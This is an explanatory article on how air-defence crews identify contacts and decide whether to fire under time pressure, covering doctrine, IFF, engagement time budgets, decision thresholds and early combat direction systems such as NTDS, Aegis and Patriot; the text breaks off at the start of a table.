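# Automation and human judgement in air-defence engagements under time pressure

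## What must an air-defence crew decide, and what can it know?

Air defence protects ships, bases, armies and cities against aircraft, missiles and drones. Air-defence systems combine radars, computers and weapons to find, follow and, if need be, shoot down objects in the air. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, report that at least 89 armed forces operate them. Two American systems recur in the history of the subject: Aegis, which the US Navy's cruisers and destroyers carry, and Patriot, a land-based missile system moved by truck.

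A small crew runs each of these systems. When radar shows something approaching, the crew must decide whether it is an attacker, a friendly aircraft or an airliner, and whether to fire, often within a few minutes and sometimes within one. They usually cannot see the aircraft, only a symbol on a screen with some numbers beside it, and they have to infer the rest from measurements, radio signals and rules about who should be flying where.

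### From detection to firing

Most of the published detail on how crews work is American, so this section uses American terms. An engagement is the firing of a weapon at an air target, together with the decisions that lead to it. It starts with a detection, when a radar pulse comes back from something. The return could have come from a flock of birds or a patch of weather, so a computer or an operator has to evaluate it before it becomes a track, the system's running record of one object's position, course, speed, height and assigned identity. The 2017 edition of *JP 3-01*, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for countering air and missile threats, treats this step as critical because units cannot share data on an object until they have a common label for it.

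Next, an operator or a program gives the track an identity such as friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile. The crew then assesses the threat by estimating where the object is heading, what it could hit and how soon, and which weapon could reach it first. Combat direction systems, the computers and displays that connect sensors to weapons, can do much of this automatically.

Permission to fire involves three kinds of authority. Identification authority is the power to decide what a track is. Commit authority is the power to prepare an engagement, for instance by ordering a battery to follow and target the object. Engagement authority is the power to order the shot, and a commander with only commit authority must ask before firing. After launch, the crew watches whether the target breaks up or flies on, then decides whether to fire again. Against ballistic missiles, the Joint Chiefs want batteries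 placed where they have time to shoot, check the result and shoot again, which also saves interceptors.

On a warship this happens in the combat information center (CIC), where the crew watches the tracks and directs the weapons. One console operator queries the contact's transponder, another reads off its height and speed, and another calls it on the radio. They report to the officers who run the air battle and to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons on the captain's behalf. The captain normally decides whether to fire, but may need permission from outside the ship. The captain of USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, got permission from his task force commander before the ship shot down the airliner Iran Air 655 in July 1988, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* (1988).

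A Patriot battery does the same job with far fewer people. The radar detects, classifies and tracks objects and guides the missiles. According to U.S. Air Forces Central, a tactical control officer, a tactical control assistant and a communications specialist judge whether a track is engageable from the engagement control station, a truck-mounted shelter. The officer authorises the shot and an enlisted operator launches the missile, according to the U.S. Army's *MOS 14E* (2019). Launcher crews outside keep missiles ready.

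How much a crew decides for itself depends on the mode of control. Under centralised control, the normal mode for engaging aircraft, the battery must ask a higher headquarters before engaging each track. Under decentralised control, the headquarters watches and steps in only to stop a shot at a friendly aircraft or to keep two batteries from firing at the same target. A battery that has lost all communications operates autonomously, and its commander takes full responsibility under the last orders received.

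Commanders also set engagement authority by type of target. In the Joint Chiefs' example, missile batteries may themselves fire at ballistic missiles, while authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays with a sector commander or higher. How a crew identifies a track can therefore change who decides whether to fire. A battery that mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile takes on a decision normally made at a higher level.

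### How a crew tells one aircraft from another

Doctrine separates two ways of naming a contact. Positive identification rests on some physical sign of what the object is, such as a coded reply, a recognisable radar emission or a pair of eyes on the aircraft. Procedural identification rests on behaviour: an aircraft that keeps to the agreed route, height and time counts as friendly, and one that breaks the rules may count as hostile. Combat identification is the effort to reach a characterisation accurate enough to support a decision to fire. (The Joint Chiefs issued a newer edition of their doctrine in April 2023. The U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* records a one-word change to that definition.)

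A track includes an object's speed, height and course. These make it easy to tell a ballistic missile from an aircraft, since the missile flies a fast and fairly predictable arc that no aircraft could follow. They are a poor guide for telling aircraft apart. A fighter on patrol and an airliner climbing away from an airport can have the same speed and height, and small drones look much alike whoever owns them. A single height reading also doesn't show whether an aircraft is climbing or diving, so someone has to compare readings over time and report the trend correctly.

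Air corridors and timetables can help a crew identify a contact. A contact inside a published airway, at the hour when a scheduled flight should be there, is probably that flight. But airliners leave late and stray from the centreline, and an attacker can use an airway too. International corridors remain open to civil aircraft, even an adversary's, until the responsible authority closes them. A contact's departure airfield is weaker evidence if fighters and airliners share it. Military pilots fly home along minimum-risk routes so that their own side's gunners will recognise them. But commanders often revise these routes during intense operations, and a friendly pilot may fail to follow them because of battle damage or outdated instructions.

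Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio query that a cooperating aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Mode 1 carries a military code for the mission, and Mode 2 carries one for the aircraft. Military and civil aircraft both use Mode 3, which civil controllers call Mode A, to send the four-digit number that air traffic control assigns. Mode C adds height, and Mode S, the newer civil mode, adds an address for the individual aircraft. None of these modes is encrypted, so an enemy can imitate them. Mode 4 and its successor, Mode 5, are encrypted, and a valid reply in either is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly.

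Silence is much weaker evidence than a valid reply, because no transponder answers "foe" and an aircraft that isn't hostile may fail to reply for many reasons. The transponder or the interrogator may be faulty, the pilot may have loaded the wrong code, or the aircraft's own body may block the antenna in a turn. Pilots also switch IFF off over enemy territory because a reply can give away their position, so planners have to specify where they turn it off and on again. Many small friendly drones carry no IFF, and an airliner cannot answer the encrypted military modes even when all its equipment works. A valid reply can also mislead, because if two aircraft fly close together on the same bearing, the crew may assign one aircraft's reply to the other's track.

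A ship or battery with the right receivers can also detect an aircraft's radar and radio emissions and match them to a type of equipment. But an attacker may keep its radar off, states on opposite sides sometimes fly the same equipment, and the library of known signals may be incomplete. The Joint Chiefs of Staff record that American forces have mistakenly attacked friendly units because they failed to recognise those units' emissions. Those forces were hunting enemy air defences, but an air-defence crew relying on emissions could make the same mistake.

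The crew can also ask the aircraft to identify itself. Ships radio these challenges on military and civil distress frequencies, and an authenticated answer that matches a radar contact counts as positive identification. A challenge works only if the pilot is listening on that frequency, understands the language, and realises that the "unknown aircraft" in the message is his own. A busy airliner crew may hear every word and still not realise that the message is meant for them.

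Shared tracks are the remaining source. Ships, aircraft and ground units exchange tracks and their own positions over Link 16, a military data link, so a crew can know about an aircraft that its own radar has not detected. But the link spreads mistaken identities as easily as correct ones. The Joint Chiefs also warn that not every participant sees the same identity information, because units have implemented the link's messages differently and have different displays. They therefore advise planners to limit the number of identity symbols. Some forces extend an identity from one aircraft to others flying in formation with it, which the doctrine calls "guilt by association". This method can label a friend as an enemy or an enemy as a friend.

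### When the crew may fire

After identifying a contact, a crew must still determine whether its rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against what a unit may fire, allow it to shoot. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of the US Army's handbook on operational law, describes two bases for using force. The first is status, which allows units to attack members of a force that the proper authority has declared hostile, even if those members have done nothing threatening. The second is conduct, which allows units to respond to a hostile act (an attack or other use of force) or to hostile intent (the threat of imminent force). "Imminent" does not necessarily mean immediate, and the unit judges it from all the facts known to it at the time.

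Higher commanders may withhold the authority to use force for a mission, but a unit commander always keeps what the handbook calls the "inherent right and obligation" to defend the unit against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. This extends to other American forces in the vicinity, but to allies or civilians only if orders provide for it, so the U.S. Air Force cautions that self-defence "may or may not extend" to others. Forces should try to calm the situation if time permits, though the rules do not require it.

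Centralised control exists so that someone with a wider view can stop a mistaken engagement. This safeguard is weakest when the crew is most frightened, because a crew that believes a contact is attacking its own ship or battery may fire without asking permission. A captain who waits for certainty in that situation may be neglecting a duty.

The word "hostile" is also ambiguous. A crew may call a contact hostile because it has evidence, such as a missile launch or enemy radar emissions, or merely because it has no reply, flight plan or agreed route for the contact. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, described the second practice after the loss of Iran Air 655, saying that the aircraft would have stayed "unidentified, assumed hostile" even without a crewman's mistaken report of a military IFF signal. An operator elsewhere who sees only the resulting symbol may be unable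 to tell why the crew chose it.

Weapons control status, an order that tells units how freely to fire, depends on the same difference. Under "weapons tight", a unit may fire only at contacts it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at any contact it has not identified as friendly, even without evidence that the contact is hostile. Under "weapons hold", it may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.

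Additional Protocol I, a 1977 law-of-war treaty that the United States has not ratified, requires forces to presume in cases of doubt that a person is a civilian and that a normally civilian object is not being used for military ends. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual used to deny that these presumptions were customary law. It departed from that position in 2023, and the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, a legal commentary, calls this the most striking of that year's amendments. It is less clear how a presumption of civilian status fits with an "assumed hostile" label on a radar screen when a crew has two minutes left.

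### The fog of war

Officials often cite the "fog of war" to explain a bad engagement. The 1988 inquiry into Iran Air 655 used the phrase, and also cited stress, task fixation and unconscious distortion of data. The phrase comes indirectly from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general and theorist, who never used it himself, as a writer for The Bulwark notes in *The ‘Fog of War’ Is No Excuse*. In *On War* he called war the realm of uncertainty and wrote that three quarters of the things on which action in war rests lie in a fog of greater or lesser uncertainty. He also compared the setting of action to a twilight in which, as in fog or moonlight, things look larger and stranger than they are.

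The difference matters because Clausewitz was describing the condition in which a commander has to judge, while the later phrase is often used to excuse bad judgement and suggests that the trouble lies wholly outside the people involved. Kiesling (2001), in *On War Without the Fog*, objects to the habit of dividing Clausewitz's thought into mental "fog" and physical "friction". On her reading, friction includes both the physical difficulty of moving and fighting armies and the intangibles that hamper the commander: fear, hardship and problems of information. This fits a CIC rather well, because the quality of the data and the state of the person reading them are hard to separate there.

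The word "fog" also lumps together four different problems with the data. Data can be missing, as when an IFF reply never comes. They can be late. An aircraft at 450 knots covers about 2.3 kilometres in ten seconds, so a delayed symbol marks a place the aircraft has already left. They can be wrong, as when a height is misread or a reply is assigned to the wrong track. They can also be contradictory, as when a contact gives a friendly code while flying what looks like an attack run, or when two ships have given one object different identities. Wrong data are probably the most dangerous because they look just like good data, whereas a crew with missing or contradictory data can at least tell that it does not know.

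### Two ways to be wrong

A crew can fail by firing at a friendly or civilian aircraft (a mistaken engagement) or by not firing in time at a real attacker (a missed engagement). If the aircraft fired at belongs to the crew's own or an allied force, the mistake is also called fratricide, or friendly fire. A crew that correctly identifies an attacker only after the last chance to intercept it has also missed the engagement.

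Measures against one error tend to raise the risk of the other, because attackers and innocent aircraft overlap on every cue. A ship that fires at any contact that closes fast and answers no query will stop most attackers, but sooner or later it will hit an airliner. If the captain also requires that the contact be descending, some airliners will be spared, but any attacker that flies level will get through. No rule removes the overlap, so the choice of rule only determines which error is more likely.

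In American doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe centralised control as a way to reduce the chance of firing on friendly aircraft, and decentralised control as a way to increase the chance that a battery engages a hostile aircraft as soon as it comes within range. They leave the balance between confidence and risk to the commander. In a mass attack by aircraft and cruise missiles, perhaps with nuclear, chemical or biological warheads, they accept that the commander may have to rely on weaker identification, and run a higher risk of friendly fire, to keep even one aircraft or missile from reaching its target.

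Better evidence, and more time to collect it, can reduce both errors at once. Under the doctrine, units should use every opportunity "within tactical timelines" to resolve doubts about a track before firing. When a fast contact is already close, the crew may have time for at most one more radio call.

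## How much time is there, and how sure should a crew be before it fires?

The time a crew has depends mostly on how far away it first sees a contact and how fast the contact is moving. In an illustrative but realistic case, a warship has its radar 16 metres above the sea, and an anti-ship missile flies towards it 5 metres above the waves at 300 metres per second. Ito (1995), in *A study of the measures of effectiveness for the JMSDF Aegis destroyer*, put most low-flying anti-ship missiles at Mach 0.8 to 0.93, or roughly 270 to 320 metres per second, and noted that one version of the French Exocet can fly only several metres above the water.

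### A time budget for one missile

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is close. The distance in kilometres at which it comes into view is about

4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height),

with both heights in metres. This is the formula that Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs*, used to study how a destroyer might defend itself against cruise missiles. In the example it gives 4.12 × (4 + 2.24), or about 25.7 kilometres. The missile covers that distance in 86 seconds.

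The crew cannot use all 86 seconds, because its interceptor needs time to fly out and has to hit the incoming missile some way from the ship. The distance matters because, as the naval analyst Norman Friedman points out in a passage Ito quotes, a missile's fragments keep travelling towards the target after a hit. Suppose the interceptor averages 800 metres per second and the nearest acceptable intercept is 5 kilometres away. The missile reaches that point 69 seconds after detection and the interceptor takes about 6 seconds to get there, so the crew must launch within 63 seconds of detection.

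That leaves time for a single shot. A crew that wants to see whether its shot worked and fire again if it didn't, which operations researchers call "shoot-look-shoot", has to start earlier. If the crew needs 5 seconds to assess the result, the first interceptor must meet the missile by 58 seconds, when the missile is still 8.4 kilometres away. The interceptor takes over 10 seconds to fly that far, so the crew has to launch it by about 47 seconds. Smith allows 10 seconds between shots, which would bring the deadline forward to about 40 seconds.

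In those 40 to 47 seconds the crew and its computers have to form a track, query the transponder, call the contact on the radio, wait for an answer and perhaps ask permission to fire. The equipment uses some of that time too. Boord and Hoffman explain in *Missile Defense Problem* that a system's reaction time determines how soon it can launch at a missile it has already detected.

If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping the missile, and the chances are independent, the extra shot cuts the share of missiles that get through from 20% to 4%. A crew that has waited until 63 seconds could get the same 4% by firing two interceptors together, but it would use two every time, and whatever made one miss might make both miss.

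Calculations like these usually leave out the hardest part of the crew's job, which is deciding whether the target is hostile. The crew has to do this within the same 47 seconds. Smith assumes that a ship that detects a missile will also classify it correctly as a threat. The research on shoot-look-shoot, which *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) traces back to the 1970s, is mainly about allocating shots and checking which threats have survived.

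In January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used nearly all the time it had to stop a missile. CENTCOM (2024), the US military command for the Middle East, announced only that the ship had shot down a cruise missile that Houthi forces had fired from Yemen. According to Tollast's *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact* (2024), officials told CNN that the ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun for last-ditch defence, had hit the missile about a mile away. Tollast gives a speed of around 1,100 kilometres per hour for Houthi cruise missiles such as the Al Mandeb 2, which would cover a mile in about five seconds. Officials quoted in The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* said American destroyers had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more, and eight miles is about 40 seconds away at that speed. Tom Karako, a missile-defence analyst,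 said in KTVZ's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* that the narrow waters there leave a captain less time to decide.

### Faster missiles, aircraft and drones

The time available varies greatly with the kind of contact. The figures below are again illustrative and assume the same ship, whose radar can detect an object with a reflecting area of one square metre at 167 kilometres, which is Smith's figure for an American destroyer.

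| Contact | Height | First seen at | Speed | Time to arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 5 m | 25.7 km | 300 m/s | 86 seconds |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 5 m | 25.7 km | 900 m/s | 29 seconds |
| Jet aircraft at cruising height | 9,000 m | 167 km | 250 m/s | 11 minutes |
| Slow drone with a hundredth of the reflecting area | 100 m | 53 km | 50 m/s | 18 minutes |

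Against the supersonic missile, the crew's last chance to launch comes 17 seconds after detection. Shoot-look-shoot is impossible because the crew would have to fire the first interceptor seven seconds before the missile came over the horizon. Real supersonic missiles also leave much less time than subsonic ones. By Smith's figures, an Exocet at Mach 0.9 takes about 79 seconds to travel from the horizon to the ship, while low-flying missiles at Mach 2.5 to 3 take 24 to 35 seconds.

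The National Research Council's *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) warned that American ships could use shoot-look-shoot only against missiles with certain combinations of speed, height and radar echo size. Some missiles already in service left time for only one shot. A ship might get no shot against a fast, low missile with a small radar echo, coming from a coast that clutters the radar picture.

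Raising the radar gives the crew more time. A radar carried by an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the same missile, flying at a height of 5 metres, from 235 kilometres away, or 13 minutes at 300 metres per second. Even if the ship cannot shoot that far, its crew can use the extra time to work out what the contact is. The National Research Council wanted the Navy to have both an elevated radar and weapons that could reach beyond the ship's horizon.

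In theory, a crew has minutes to respond to an aircraft or drone. It has less time if the aircraft takes off nearby. The airliner that USS Vincennes shot down had taken off only minutes earlier. A slow drone can also stay hidden in radar clutter until it is much closer than 53 kilometres. But the main difficulty with a drone is usually working out whose it is.

Ballistic missiles climb far above the horizon and their path is easy to recognise, but they come down very fast. A Patriot officer told U.S. Air Forces Central that operators may have as little as 30 seconds to decide whether to engage. When Iran attacked Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, the Patriot crews knew that they would have "approximately two minutes, 120 seconds", according to General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had also heard growing talk of an attack that day and had orders to point their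 missiles north, so much of the identification was done before anything appeared on the radar.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a crew has reached its last launch time and must either fire or hold. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, C_F the cost of a mistaken engagement and C_M the cost of a missed one. If the crew fires, it pays C_F whenever the contact is friendly or civilian, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_F. If it holds, it pays C_M whenever the contact is an attacker, so the expected cost is p × C_M. Firing has the lower expected cost when

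p > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If failing to fire at an attacker and firing at something else are equally bad, the crew should fire when the contact is more likely hostile than not. If missing an attacker is ten times worse, the crew should fire when there is more than a 1/11 (about 9%) chance that the contact is hostile, so it can be right to fire at something that is probably not an attacker. If firing by mistake is ten times worse, the threshold rises to about 91%.

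An interceptor's reliability doesn't affect the threshold if it is the same against every target, because one that misses 20% of the time spares 20% of the friendly aircraft as well as 20% of the attackers. Another layer of defence raises the threshold. If a gun like Phalanx has an even chance of stopping a missile that the crew lets past, the expected loss from holding fire halves and the threshold rises from 9% to about 17%.

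No commander gives a crew a number like this, but weapons control status partly serves the same purpose. "Weapons free" allows a crew to fire on much weaker evidence than "weapons tight" does.

Lowering the threshold does not improve the evidence. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar and psychologists later applied to people, treats the threshold, or how much evidence the observer demands, as separate from how well that evidence distinguishes attackers from everything else. Smith's radar shows how steep the trade-off between detection and false alarms can be. It detects its standard target 90% of the time, with a false-alarm probability of one in 100 million. By his formula, raising detection to 95% without a stronger signal would raise the false-alarm probability to about one in 8,000. Only a stronger signal relative to the noise improves both. A crew reading speeds,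 heights and transponder replies faces the same kind of trade-off, though nobody can calculate it as precisely.

### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

To know p, a crew also has to consider how rare attackers are. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, reviewed Patriot's performance in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the first 30 days, coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties (single-aircraft flights), while Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles. The board called this a "4,000-to-1 friendly-to-enemy ratio", though it is closer to 4,600 to 1.

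An identification test that flagged 99% of hostile contacts and only 0.1% of friendly ones would probably flag all nine missiles, but also about 41 of the 41,000 flights. Only nine of those 50 contacts would be hostile, which is 18%, or about 20% with the board's rounded ratio.

This applies Bayes' rule, which combines the odds before a test with the strength of the test's result. A hostile contact is 990 times as likely as a friendly one to set off this test. That is very strong evidence, but it doesn't outweigh starting odds of 4,600 to 1 against the contact being hostile, so a contact that sets off the test is still probably friendly.

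If a missed engagement is ten times as bad as a mistaken one, the threshold is 9%, so the crew should fire at every flagged contact. Over the month it would shoot at 41 friendly aircraft to engage nine missiles. By the formula this is justified, because missing nine missiles would be as bad as 90 mistaken engagements. An air commander would be unlikely to accept that. Patriot batteries actually fired on two friendly aircraft, or about one for every 20,000 sorties, so the 0.1% false-alarm rate is far too high for that war. Even so, a rule that could lead a crew to fire 41 such shots needs closer examination.

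### Which base rate?

The count of nine includes only the missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. The Army's report documented 23 Iraqi missile launches, according to *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003). Including all 23 doubles the calculated chance that a flagged contact is hostile, to about 36%.

The count of flights is less certain, because several batteries could see the same aircraft. The Defense Science Board estimated that with 60 Patriot fire units in the field, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft. If each of 2.5 million observations had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, there would be 2,500 false alarms, and a flagged contact would have less than a 1% chance of being hostile. But this overcorrects, because many batteries would never have seen a given flight. The errors are also not independent, since an aircraft with a dead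 transponder looks suspicious to every battery that queries it.

A deeper problem with both counts is that they give the odds for a random flight, while a crew is looking at a contact at a certain place and time, moving in a certain way. Few of the 41,000 sorties can have involved a steep dive straight at a Patriot battery, so missiles must have made up a larger share of the contacts that did this. The crew needs the base rate for contacts like the one on its screen, and nobody can look that up in the middle of a war. If the crew allows for the dive in its starting odds, it must not count the dive again as part of the test.

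A launch alert can greatly change the odds that a contact is hostile. Suppose an alert reports one missile heading for a sector where ten friendly aircraft are flying. The starting odds are then 10 to 1 against any one contact being the missile, and a contact that the same test flags is 99% likely to be it. Even if nine in ten alerts are false, the probability is about 91%.

This makes warnings very valuable, but their value depends on the test staying as accurate as it was. A frightened crew may read ambiguous signs as threatening because of the alert, which counts the warning twice, once in the odds and once in the crew's reading of the screen. If the crew's false-alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 5%, and nine alerts in ten are false, a flagged contact has only about a 17% chance of being hostile.

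### What waiting is worth

The threshold formula includes only two options, firing and holding, but before the last launch time the crew can also look again. In the time budget above, the crew loses almost nothing by waiting during the first 47 seconds. If it waits past 47 seconds, it loses the chance of a second shot, and if it waits past 63 seconds, it can no longer engage the target.

In an illustrative case, a contact at the 47-second mark has an 18% chance of being hostile. Failing to engage a hostile contact counts as a loss of 10 units, engaging one that isn't hostile counts as a loss of 1, and each interceptor works 80% of the time. One more check is available, which would flag 95% of attackers and wrongly flag 10% of friendly aircraft.

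- If the crew fires now, the expected cost is about 0.89. Nearly all of it comes from the 82% chance that the contact is friendly.
- If the crew waits for the check and fires only if the contact fails it, the expected cost is about 0.51, even though the crew has given up its second shot.

So the crew should wait, even though 18% is above the 9% threshold. With these numbers, waiting is the best choice whenever the chance that the contact is hostile is between about 1% and 31%. Above that range, the second shot is worth more than the extra information. A single threshold is the right rule only when no time is left. A crew that applies it earlier will fire at friendly aircraft that one more check would have saved.

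An extra check is useful only if it could change the decision. Another radio call to an aircraft that has not answered three may add very little, because whatever made the pilot miss those calls will probably make him miss the next one.

After Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former chief weapons inspector, told SpaceNews that operators could probably have more say in the decision to fire without adding much time. The calculation supports him only where a crew has seconds to spare before its launch deadline.

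### Whose lives are on the scale?

Everything above assumes that a missed engagement is ten times as harmful as a mistaken one. Baker Spring, an analyst at the Heritage Foundation, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives in Iraq. If that is right, each of the nine missiles would have killed more than 20 people on average, while the two mistaken engagements killed three aircrew in total. Counting only deaths, a missed engagement would then be more than ten times as harmful. But Spring was guessing how many people the missiles would have killed if they had landed.

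The ratio also depends on what the contact would be if it isn't an attacker. Suppose a missile would kill 40 sailors, and the contact must be either a missile or an airliner with 200 people aboard. Counting lives alone, the threshold for firing is a 200/240, or 83%, chance that the contact is hostile. If the alternative is a fighter with one pilot, the threshold is 1/41, or about 2%. Two crews with the same evidence about whether a contact is hostile could reasonably make opposite decisions because one of their ships is under an airway.

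Counting all lives equally ignores whose lives are at risk, which matters here. A missed engagement endangers the crew and the people it defends, while a mistaken one endangers passengers or allied pilots. Sailors accept some risk when they go to war, unlike airline passengers. A captain has a duty to defend the ship, and the law of war protects civilians, but neither determines how to weigh the crew's lives against those of civilians. A crew that believes it is about to die can't realistically be expected to weigh strangers' lives exactly as an outsider would.

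Shooting down a third friendly jet would probably harm a coalition more than shooting down the first, because pilots would stop trusting their own air defences and commanders might have to restrict flying. This is one reason 41 mistaken engagements in a month would be intolerable even if each decision to fire, considered alone, were correct under the formula.

Larry Lewis, who wrote a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses study, suggests shifting some of the risk onto machines. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, he argues for "tactical patience", which could mean letting an uncrewed platform move closer to find out whether a threat is real. If the enemy destroys the platform, nobody dies. If losing it were a tenth as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft, a crew would need to be 91% sure that a target was hostile before firing to defend it. A destroyer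 has hundreds of people aboard, so its captain can wait only while the ship still has time to shoot.

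## What does a combat direction system do by itself, and what is left to the crew?

A combat direction system does the plotting and arithmetic that sailors once did by hand, and in some modes it also fires weapons. Navies began to build these systems after the Second World War, when crews could no longer keep up with the aircraft on their radar screens.

### From grease pencils to computers

David Boslaugh, a retired captain who worked on the US Navy's first computerised system, describes the older method in *No Damned Computer is Going to Tell Me What to DO*. Sailors read aircraft positions off a radar screen and plotted them on a table. They worked out course and speed from successive plots, then pencilled in height, identity and track number. Other sailors copied the tracks in grease pencil onto a clear plastic screen, writing backwards so that officers on the far side could read them.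 Each ship in a task force watched one wedge of the sky and read its tracks to the others over the radio.

Plotting by hand was slow. The Australian navy still did it in 1970, and an experienced operator there could call out about twelve positions a minute. With twelve aircraft to follow, he could update each position once a minute, and a jet at 500 knots covers 15 kilometres in that time.

In Royal Navy exercises in 1948, crews using the method could handle about 12 simultaneous raids, each of one or more aircraft, but above 20 they were overwhelmed, regardless of their size or experience. In similar American exercises in 1950, crews never recorded a quarter of the attackers and assigned a gun or a fighter to only about three quarters of the rest. So about 44% of the attackers would have met no defence, even if every gun and fighter had hit its target.

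Britain had an early lead in automating this work. Its Comprehensive Display System, which went to sea on six ships from 1957, let operators label the objects on a radar screen and combined them in a single display (Wikipedia, *Comprehensive Display System*). The Naval Review's *The Information Age and Naval Command & Control* describes a 1959 exercise in which the carrier HMS Victorious used a new display system to direct its fighters. They coped with so many raids that the Americans suspected the ship of carrying far more fighters than it had. By 1961 the Royal Navy was preparing to install another system, Action Data Automation, in HMS Eagle. A minister told Parliament that its cost was secret (Hansard, 1961).

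The American system was the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS), which two naval engineers, Irvin McNally and Edward Svendsen, worked out in 1955. McNally wanted each ship to share tracks automatically with other ships and to process 1,000 of them at once, a figure the Navy later cut to 250, according to Boslaugh's *McNally's Challenge, Conceptualizing the Naval Tactical Data System*. ETHW's *Legacy of NTDS* reports that ten American ships had NTDS at sea by the end of 1965.

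In 1962 several officers about to take command of new missile ships told the project office that they would sail with the Naval Tactical Data System (NTDS) but wouldn't switch it on. The office assured them that NTDS would never fire their weapons on its own. McNally and Svendsen had designed it to rank attackers and recommend a weapon for each, with a person operating the firing key. The later Aegis and Patriot systems can fire without a separate order for each shot.

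### From radar return to missile

The computer first turns radar returns into tracks. It predicts where an object will be at the next sweep, looks for a return near that spot, and uses the difference to correct its estimate of course and speed. On the first NTDS ships, an operator had to pick out each return and send its position to the computer. The crew sees a symbol for each track on the radar picture and can call up its number, course, speed and height.

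The computer can also remove tracks. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an Aegis setting called Drop-Track, which deletes tracks that match preset criteria for false ones, such as those that weather produces. This reduces clutter on the display, but if the criteria wrongly match a real object, the operator will not see it.

The system then merges reports from different sensors and ships. Each ship's computer needs its ship's precise position, because otherwise one aircraft may appear as two tracks. The system can also wrongly merge two aircraft into one track. Even when a merge is correct, the computer drops one of the two track numbers, and anyone still using that number may be asking about nothing, or about a different aircraft that has since received it. McNally's design let operators display only their own ship's tracks, or only those received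 over the data link, so they could at least find out where a track came from.

The computer can propose an identity for a track. Aegis does this using "doctrine statements", which are stored if-then rules that the crew activates in advance. One kind automatically sends an IFF query to any aircraft in a chosen area. Another labels a track friendly, unknown or hostile based on its location, speed, course and IFF reply. A hypothetical rule might label a track hostile if it is within 40 kilometres, is flying towards the ship at more than 200 metres per second, and has not answered an IFF query.

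People use rules like this too. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, told sailors that if time was short and the correct IFF reply didn't come, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The computer applies such a rule faster and more consistently than a sailor. But a sailor may remember that a scheduled flight is running late, while the computer can account for the delay only if someone has given it the timetable and a rule for late departures.

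Threat evaluation and weapon assignment, which follows identification, means ranking tracks by danger and matching weapons to them. NTDS was meant to rank every hostile or unknown track and recommend a gun, a missile system or a fighter for each. The crew could see the recommendation and reject it. Once someone had assigned a weapon, a line on the display would join it to its target.

Even before NTDS, the missile ships' equipment calculated when a target would come into range and recommended a time to fire. Guidance was automatic from the start, because no one could have steered the missiles by hand. For the long-range Talos missile, a computer on the ship calculated steering commands and sent them by radio. The smaller Terrier followed the centre of a radar beam that the ship kept on the target. Once a missile is in flight, the crew mainly decides whether to stop the engagement, if the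 system allows it, and whether to fire again.

### Scoring three tracks

Navies don't publish the formulas that their systems use to rank threats, but a simple one shows how such a ranking works. Suppose a ship's computer scores each track as

100 × identity × 60 / (60 + t) × 5 / (5 + d),

where t is the number of seconds until the aircraft is closest to the ship and d is how close it will come, in kilometres. Identity counts as 1 for a hostile track, 0.5 for an unknown one and 0 for a friendly one.

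Three aircraft are flying at 250 metres per second. Aircraft A is 30 kilometres north of the ship and 15 kilometres east of it, and is flying due south. It will be closest to the ship in 30,000 / 250 = 120 seconds, at a distance of 15 kilometres. Aircraft B is flying straight at the ship from 45 kilometres away, and aircraft C is doing the same from 15 kilometres away.

| Track | Identity | Time to closest approach | Closest approach | Score |
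|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hostile | 120 seconds | 15 km | 8.3 |
| B | Unknown | 180 seconds | 0 km | 12.5 |
| C | Friendly | 60 seconds | 0 km | 0 |

The unknown aircraft outranks the hostile one because it is coming straight at the ship. That result depends on the 5 in the formula, which sets how quickly the score falls with distance. If the designers had chosen 20 instead, A would score 19 and come first.

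Identity matters even more. If C's transponder fails and its label changes to "unknown", its score jumps from 0 to 25 and it goes from the bottom of the list to the top, even though its flight path hasn't changed and the computer has done every calculation correctly. If a rule labels it "hostile", it scores 50.

Now suppose that C has become "unknown" and the ship has one missile and one gun ready. The missile has an 80% chance of stopping any of the three aircraft. The gun has a 60% chance of stopping C and can't reach the others. Firing the missile at C, the top-ranked track, would remove 80% of 25, or 20 points of expected threat. Firing both weapons at C would remove 23. Firing the gun at C and the missile at B would remove 15 + 10 = 25, so the computer recommends that.

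This plan assigns shots at a friendly aircraft and an unidentified one, but not at the only confirmed attacker. A crew under "weapons tight" would have to reject both shots, because it has identified neither contact as hostile. If a rule had labelled B and C "hostile", the weapons control status would no longer stop the crew from firing.

### How Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx fire

Kahn and colleagues set the published modes of Aegis and Patriot side by side and find them very similar. ("SM" stands for Standard Missile, the weapon that Aegis guides.)

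| Aegis | Patriot | What the machine does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|
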